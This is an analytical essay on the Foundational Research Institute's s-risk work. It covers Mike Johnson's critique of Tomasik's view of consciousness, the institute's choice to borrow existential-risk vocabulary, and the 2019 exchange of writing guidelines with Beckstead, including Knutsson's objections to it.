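In July 2017 Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, which looks for a mathematical description of conscious experience, published *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*. He praised the Foundational Research Institute for taking suffering seriously and being willing to seem weird, but argued that its theory of consciousness made its goal impossible to reach.

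Johnson was mainly criticizing Tomasik, who holds that "consciousness" is a loose word for many kinds of information processing, much as "life" is a loose word for many chemical processes. On this view, there is no hidden fact about whether a program really suffers, and people have to decide where to draw the line. Johnson invented the word "gnireffus" ("suffering" backwards) and imagined someone who calls it the most terrible thing in the cosmos but says everyone must decide for themselves what it is. Few people would join a campaign against something so loosely defined.

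Such a theory was dangerous in practice because it could not settle disputes. Tomasik believed that animals suffer a great deal, while Yudkowsky, who also thought of minds as computations, was confident that they don't suffer at all. Since two people with such similar theories disagreed about animals, Johnson saw little hope that people would agree about whether an AI's subroutines suffer.

He also argued that nobody can say objectively which computation an object is performing. For example, under some contrived interpretation, the moving pieces in a shaken bag of popcorn simulate a person being tortured. Tomasik himself had written that computations depend on an observer's interpretation.

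Daniel had told Johnson privately that the word "table" is as vague as "suffering" and that nobody finds this a problem. Johnson answered that people use "table" in familiar settings, whereas the institute wanted to apply "suffering" to simulated brains and video game characters, where ordinary usage gives no guidance.

In the 76 comments, some readers disputed the popcorn argument. AlexMennen thought that most physical processes have only a few reasonable interpretations. Another commenter borrowed a test from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, under which the popcorn is not doing the computation if access to it would not help anyone solve a problem faster. Tomasik found the test helpful but not decisive, since researchers had once used ripples in water to help process information.

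The institute's staff mostly replied that Johnson had mistaken one colleague's philosophy for the whole group's. Sotala was not convinced by that philosophy, and none of the three papers he was working on depended on it. Gloor said that people who believe in objective facts about consciousness had worked there. Until 2016 the institute had considered roughly suffering-focused values almost essential in its researchers, but it had since relaxed even that. Tomasik said his concern for suffering came from a visceral feeling that nothing else is comparably important, and that he would keep it even if consciousness turned out to be an objective property. Sotala said he would much rather see a universe full of flourishing minds than a dead one, as long as people first took care of those who were suffering enormously.

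Johnson accepted that the institute looked different from the inside, though its website gave outsiders good reason to share his impression. Tomasik explained that the staff had planned to publish an article defending a rival theory alongside his own but never wrote it.

Wei Dai raised a different complaint, continuing his argument with Christiano from the month before. Gloor had said that many at the institute did not regard open-ended moral reflection as automatically the prudent choice. He would gladly let wiser advisers decide which computations count as suffering, but he had thought hard about population ethics and did not want to hand those values over to a process whose results he could not foresee. Dai replied that this attitude, together with the institute's confidence about unsettled questions, put him off most, and that he had no values he wanted to lock in yet. Gloor conceded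 that reflection was the more cooperative policy, but regretted that projects supposedly good from every point of view often did not look very good from his.

Johnson's criticism matters most for the s-risks that involve simple programs. A detailed copy of a human brain would behave and report its feelings as a person does, so people with very different theories might agree that it could suffer. They would have much less basis for agreement about a worker program that only registers errors. If 10³⁰ such programs were running, two of Tomasik's readers might disagree about whether this was the worst disaster in history or nothing bad at all, and on Tomasik's theory neither would be factually mistaken.

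## Why did the institute use the language of existential risk?

The institute's researchers named the problem after existential risk and explained it with Bostrom's definition, probably mainly because they wanted to influence people who already worked on existential risk and who often discussed the future as a choice between survival and extinction. They also wanted to cooperate with those people, and this shaped what they wrote. They could have presented astronomical suffering as the largest problem in animal welfare instead. The institute's parent organisation, the Effective Altruism Foundation, had run projects on farm animals and wild animals, and Daniel compared s-risks to factory farming. There is less evidence that in 2016 the researchers were trying to distance themselves from negative utilitarianism, although this was an explicit concern by 2019.

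### A field that talked mostly about extinction

The institute's researchers pointed out a confusion about the term "existential risk" early and gave examples, as we would expect if the institute wanted to correct it. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's text of the 2016 essay, Althaus and Gloor complain that people often use the term interchangeably with "risks of extinction" and so leave out the quality of the future.

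A footnote gives two examples of "existential risk" being used to mean extinction risk. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge described its subject as "human extinction-level risks" from technology. The journalist Ross Andersen, writing about Bostrom, mentioned "human extinction risks" in one sentence and called them "these existential risks" in the next. Andersen's article is the better example, because the centre may have chosen to study only the risks that could cause extinction. The complaint about this usage almost certainly comes from the original essay, as the date on the mission statement suggests.

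Two examples don't show that the confusion was common, but other people noticed it too. Bostrom had made a similar remark in 2013, and Daniel wrote in his notes that he had seen people equate the two. Knutsson, a former researcher at the institute, later complained that a Centre for Effective Altruism syllabus, which listed seven texts on the far future, left out philosophers with pessimistic views about creating new lives. He was not a neutral observer, but the syllabus suggests that the usual reading on the subject was still narrow in 2019.

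A wish to correct this confusion explains why the institute discussed existential risk, but not why it kept the term, which Althaus and Gloor could have dropped. They contrasted s-risks with existential risks, while Daniel later called s-risks a subclass of existential risk. Both approaches correct the habit of thinking only about extinction, but Daniel's was easier for his audience to accept, because people who worked on existential risk could see s-risks as a neglected part of their own subject.

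### An audience that accepted the premises

To persuade a general audience to worry about s-risks, a speaker has to argue that the far future matters, that superintelligence is possible, that civilisation could spread through space, that programs can suffer, and that all this might go badly. Suppose each step convinces half of the listeners who are still following. After five steps, only

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent

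are left. An audience that already accepts the first three needs only two more steps, and 25 per cent are left.

Daniel skipped the steps that such an audience already accepted, as we would expect if the institute chose its vocabulary for them. He left the case for superintelligence to Bostrom's book and built on technologies that people worried about AI already took seriously. He also noted that AI safety had won support despite seeming strange, and concluded that solid arguments could win support for other "seemingly weird cause areas". This made people who already accepted AI safety an obvious audience for s-risks.

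The foundation stated this strategy in its plans for 2020, published in December 2019. It explained that research on s-risks needed computer scientists, economists, political scientists and philosophers. Longtermists, who consider improving the long-term future a key moral priority, included people with these backgrounds and already shared the foundation's aims to some extent. The foundation therefore focused on making s-risk reduction "a well-established priority in that community".

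In the same post, the Effective Altruism Foundation mentions four years of hard work to bring people focused on s-risks closer to those focused on existential risk. The essay and the talk both date from those years. This is the most direct evidence that the institute wrote for this audience, though the foundation was looking back and did not discuss the choice of the word "s-risk".

According to the foundation, the two groups collaborated little until 2018 despite their shared vocabulary, and its work on s-risks received less attention as a result. The foundation's staff may also have doubted that the term always helped. In 2019 they ran two events called "S-risk research workshop", one for junior researchers and one for a mixed group. But when they invited 21 researchers from leading institutes and AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI, they called the event "Preventing disvalue from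 AI".

### Cooperation with people who want humanity to survive

If cooperation was a motive, one would expect the institute's researchers not to oppose work on survival, even when their own arguments counted against it. Tomasik took this approach years before anyone used the short form "s-risk". In March 2013 he wrote that he would press a button to prevent humans from settling the galaxy if he had to choose at once, but that same month he recommended an alliance with the people who wanted to settle it. In an abstract from April 2015, he advised readers to reduce future suffering "without opposing others' spacefaring dreams".

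Tomasik's reasons were partly strategic. He preferred a good chance of getting part of what he wanted to a tiny chance of getting all of it. As a hypothetical example, if space colonisation would cause 100 units of suffering and a campaign against it had a 1 per cent chance of success, the campaign would prevent 1 unit on average. A compromise with a 50 per cent chance of producing safeguards that prevent 10 units would prevent 5 on average. Tomasik also did not rule out that colonisation would reduce suffering, in which case a successful campaign would do harm.

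Tomasik suggested that the two sides might even redirect donations that would otherwise cancel out. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for space settlement and another plans to give the same amount to a campaign against it, both could instead fund a project they agree on. But if supporters of colonisation showed no interest in reducing suffering, he thought people on his side should stop cooperating until they did.

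Althaus and Gloor ended their essay with similar advice. In the current text, they write that everyone working to reduce s-risks should aim to compromise with people who want humanity to have a cosmic future. They admit that putting anything above s-risks "may feel unacceptable to some of us", but say that other people's views "often also have their legitimacy". Instead of fighting efforts to keep humanity alive, readers should "complement these efforts by taking care of the things that could go wrong". The phrase "some of us" shows that they were addressing their own allies as well as the existential-risk researchers they hoped to win over.

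This advice is more than politeness, because the essay's exchange-rate rule gave some of those allies a reason to oppose work on survival.

Daniel illustrated the idea with travellers sharing a vehicle. The road ahead is difficult and could lead to anything from a "hellish thunderstorm" to a beautiful summer day. Some passengers mainly want to avoid the storm and others mainly want to reach the sunshine, but they all care about the far future and are locked in together. Daniel thought it might be best for now to compare maps and agree on how to handle their disagreements. His comparison leaves out the disagreement that would be hardest to settle, which is whether to end the journey altogether.

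The institute's wish to cooperate explains this advice well but only partly explains the vocabulary. Tomasik had been urging compromise for years without the term "s-risk", and people can cooperate without sharing a name for the problem. The name probably helped because it made suffering and extinction sound like two dangers to avoid in shaping the future.

### An appeal to many moral views

The institute may also have wanted to describe the problem in a way that did not depend on its own moral outlook. If so, its researchers would probably have argued that s-risks matter even to people who don't put suffering first. Althaus and Gloor did so in their summary, where they called reducing s-risks a plausible priority for "many value systems". The phrase also appears in the Center on Long-Term Risk's older summary, so the institute did not add it when it changed the definition. Daniel told his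 audience in 2017 that intense involuntary suffering is bad according to all plausible ethical views.

Almost everyone can accept Daniel's claim, but it does not show how important s-risks are, because people can agree that something is bad, such as a headache, without considering it a priority. Daniel acknowledged this by asking whether preventing s-risks was the best use of an effective altruist's limited time and money.

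Althaus and Gloor also had an argument for people who are unsure which moral view is right. Such people can imagine a "moral parliament" in which each view has seats in proportion to how plausible they find it. If they give a 30 per cent chance to the view that reducing suffering comes first, that view gets 30 seats out of 100. Its delegates would lose a straight vote, but they could bargain, for instance by giving way on other issues in return for money to reduce s-risks. Althaus and Gloor expected suffering reduction to get "many votes" and therefore significant resources, though someone who gives the view a 1 per cent chance would give it only one seat.

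Althaus and Gloor also applied moral uncertainty to their own side. They argued that people who care strongly about suffering might be wrong, and so should welcome some efforts to preserve humanity's "option value", the benefit of being able to decide later. Tomasik, whose work they built on, was more sceptical. He objected that this argument assumes future people will choose well, when they might use any great new source of power to create more minds, some of which would suffer terribly.

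Gloor described his intentions in June 2017, nine months after the essay, during the online discussion of Daniel's talk. A reader had complained that a person could read the essay's summary, introduction and conclusion without learning that s-risks might be far more important than existential risks. Gloor agreed only from a suffering-focused point of view. He replied that he and Althaus had for that reason deliberately written the essay in a "balanced" way. It pointed out different perspectives and made no very strong claims.

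This is the clearest statement by either author of their aims. It shows that the essay was restrained on purpose, and Gloor's reason was that a stronger claim would have been true only on some moral views. However, he was explaining the essay's tone and conclusions, not its use of the language of existential risk. A balanced tone also suits a group that wants to cooperate or to win over sceptics, so the comment is consistent with more than one motive.

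### Distance from negative utilitarianism

Before the institute published anything about s-risks, people had accused negative utilitarians of favouring the end of the world. Knutsson quotes a 2013 essay by Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian "would support the destruction of the world (even by violent means)". Knutsson considers this misleading because classical utilitarianism has a similar implication. If only total well-being matters, it would be right to kill everyone and replace them with beings who had more of it in total.

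A group worried about this accusation would avoid the label "negative utilitarianism". Althaus and Gloor do not mention it in the main text of their essay, and Daniel does not mention it in his notes. They refer instead to "suffering-focused" values or ethics, which is also more accurate. Tomasik's wording suggests that he had thought about the label's reputation. In March 2013 he warned on the forum that "negative-leaning utilitarians" must not become a "despised group", and in the essay on the institute's website he gives the same warning about "suffering reducers". He compares the danger to the way some people associate critics of technology with the Unabomber, who killed people with mail bombs.

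Such a group would also avoid making extinction look attractive, but the institute does not seem to have done so. Althaus and Gloor referred to "mere" extinction, and argued that on some values it is bad to make survival more likely. Daniel called s-risks outcomes "even worse than extinction". Comparing the two risks makes it easy to see extinction as the lesser evil, so the language of existential risk was a poor choice for anyone who mainly wanted to avoid that impression.

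The concern became explicit in 2019, when Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, advised people how to write about s-risks. Althaus and Gloor were both among the four authors. They worried about readers who combined three beliefs:

- the future will probably contain more bad than good;
- people should do whatever they think has the best expected results, even against common-sense morality and the wishes of nearly everyone else;
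- people should act on their ideas literally and look for unconventional ways to achieve their goals.

Holding all three beliefs would not necessarily make someone dangerous, but the authors thought it greatly increased the risk. They did not want to discourage the third, which they considered a core idea of effective altruism, and they already argued against the second, which left the first. If 20 per cent of 10,000 readers accept the first belief, 5 per cent of those also accept the second, and 10 per cent of those who accept both also accept the third, then ten people hold all three. If writers halved the number who accept the first, only five would.

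The authors knew of no violence. They thought an attempt to cause extinction would probably fail or backfire and so increase suffering. They also feared losing access to AI researchers, donors and talented recruits, and repeated Tomasik's phrase "despised group".

They wrote that their community had "always taken great pains" to avoid encouraging violence. That may be true, but they now recommended that writers generally discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". Althaus and Gloor had not done this in their essay, which included a long section arguing that the future would contain more suffering than people assumed. If their main concern in 2016 had been to distance themselves from negative utilitarianism, they would probably have written a different essay.

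### Was the framing only a tactic?

The institute was open about its suffering-focused values, which suggests that it did not adopt the language of existential risk to hide them. Althaus and Gloor referred readers to its case for suffering-focused ethics and wrote that, especially from that perspective, s-risks should come before extinction risks. They also gave separate advice to "those with suffering-focused values". Some of the researchers' reasons for cooperating were plainly strategic, however, and a suspicious reader could conclude that the institute borrowed a respectable vocabulary to promote an unpopular moral view.

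In his notes, Daniel states that the institute "is committed to a family of different views, which we call suffering-focused ethics", but this is weaker evidence for 2017 because he updated the passage in June 2019. The foundation was just as open with donors later that year. It listed giving significant weight to some form of suffering-focused ethics among the reasons to donate, and recommended that people who did not share its priorities give elsewhere.

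The institute had a strategic reason to use Bostrom's terms, but they also fitted the subject. His definition of existential risk already covered many s-risks.

### What the framing cost

Naming s-risks after existential risks, or x-risks, encouraged people to compare the two. Daniel compared their probabilities without any estimate to support him, and readers on LessWrong were soon guessing how much worse and how much less likely s-risks were. If the institute had presented the problem as an extension of factory farming, people would still have asked how likely it was, but they would have had less reason to measure it against extinction.

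The balanced tone also had a drawback. Gloor agreed with his critic that the essay had worryingly failed to convey how important s-risks could be. The current introduction states that, from a suffering-focused perspective, s-risks should take priority over extinction risks, but a reader without that perspective could easily see s-risks as just one risk among many.

Some people feared that suffering-focused ethics would disappear from view as its supporters tried to fit in. The foundation's own account gives this fear some support. After asking other effective altruists for feedback, the foundation decided to do less public advocacy of its moral views and more research on reducing s-risks, though it said it considered the research more important anyway.

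### The exchange of guidelines

The foundation wrote its guidelines as one half of an exchange. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) was the other half, and gave matching advice to people who write about existential risk. Nick Beckstead then worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of effective altruist causes. Those who endorsed his advice included 80,000 Hours, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman.

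| | Advice to writers on s-risks (Vollmer and colleagues) | Advice to writers on existential risk (Beckstead) |
|---|---|---|
| **What to discuss** | Practical ways to reduce s-risks | The possibility that humanity survives but the future goes badly |
| **What not to suggest** | That causing extinction might be a good idea | That longtermism is only about preventing extinction |
| **How to treat disagreement** | Include some of the best arguments against suffering-focused views | Point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers may reject |
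| **If cooperation conflicts with honesty** | Choose honesty | Choose the truth |

Beckstead also recommended reading the 2016 essay, Daniel's talk and the paper by Sotala and Gloor. Three years after Althaus and Gloor complained that people equated existential risk with extinction, leading organisations in the field had endorsed a document that warned against giving a similar impression. The endorsement is good evidence that the institute had reached its intended audience, though it does not prove that anyone changed how they wrote.

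Knutsson saw the exchange very differently. Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's directors, sent him both documents on 18 July 2019. Torges was excited about the arrangement, even though it meant the foundation would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". In return, he expected more widely read texts to take its concerns into account. He said the foundation had already commented on material by 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book. That month, the Open Philanthropy Project awarded the foundation $1 million over two years, and Beckstead was one of the grant's two investigators.

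Knutsson, by then a doctoral student in Stockholm, asked to leave the institute's website and published his criticism in October. He objected that the guidelines applied even to scholarly publications and that the foundation was circulating them privately. The guidelines encouraged authors to cite Beckstead and his colleagues and to keep quiet about a rival view. Torges had also asked Knutsson whether he would consider changing the title or abstract of a paper already accepted by a journal. The paper argued that the problem of world destruction affects classical utilitarians as well as negative ones. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not press him. Knutsson thought the arrangement went against the scientific ideal of letting ideas compete, but he did not accuse the foundation's staff of bad intentions.

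His most serious question was whether the grant depended on the guidelines. He reported that a conversation with one of the foundation's managers gave him the impression that the grant might not have gone ahead without them. He asked both organisations, but neither answered. The Effective Altruism Foundation later wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase interest in s-risks among major funders, and gave this grant as an example. This confirms that the foundation connected the grant with the guidelines, but it doesn't show that the Open Philanthropy Project made them a condition.

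Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation, because the people behind the arrangement had promoted moral views that could justify killing. This is a fair point about the philosophy, but Beckstead had also asked writers on his own side to emphasise ideas that discourage extremism, and had warned that naive reasoning about consequences could lead people to do harm.

Both documents tell writers to put honesty first, which weakens the charge of censorship. But Knutsson had access only to the September 2019 version of the foundation's guidelines, and he suspected that the foundation had softened it after he complained. The wording he saw in July may have been harsher.

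In its plans for 2020, the foundation defended the guidelines as a matter of responsibility. If its writings persuaded people to prioritise s-risks, it wanted those people to reject violence and cooperate with others. It conceded that it should have asked for feedback more systematically and published the documents sooner, and then made both public.

A commenter on the plans thought the exchange was unequal because nearly everyone considers astronomical suffering bad, so writers on existential risk gave up little by mentioning it, while suffering-focused writers had to weaken the case for their own values. The foundation replied that both documents contained similar requests and that balanced arguments were more persuasive to effective altruists. It also promised to review the arrangement after a year. The commenter came to think the exchange might be fair.

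The published texts support part of the objection. Beckstead did ask writers to make a concession about values, by pointing out when they were assuming that it is very good to create many happy generations. But he did not tell them to avoid a whole subject, whereas the foundation advised its own side not to discuss how bad the future might be overall.

The commenter also asked whether people could still argue against work on extinction risk, or for voluntary human extinction, if they did so honestly and civilly. The foundation said of the first, "sure, that seems fine". It was more cautious about arguments for voluntary extinction, which it thought might inspire riskier writing, depending on the framing and context.
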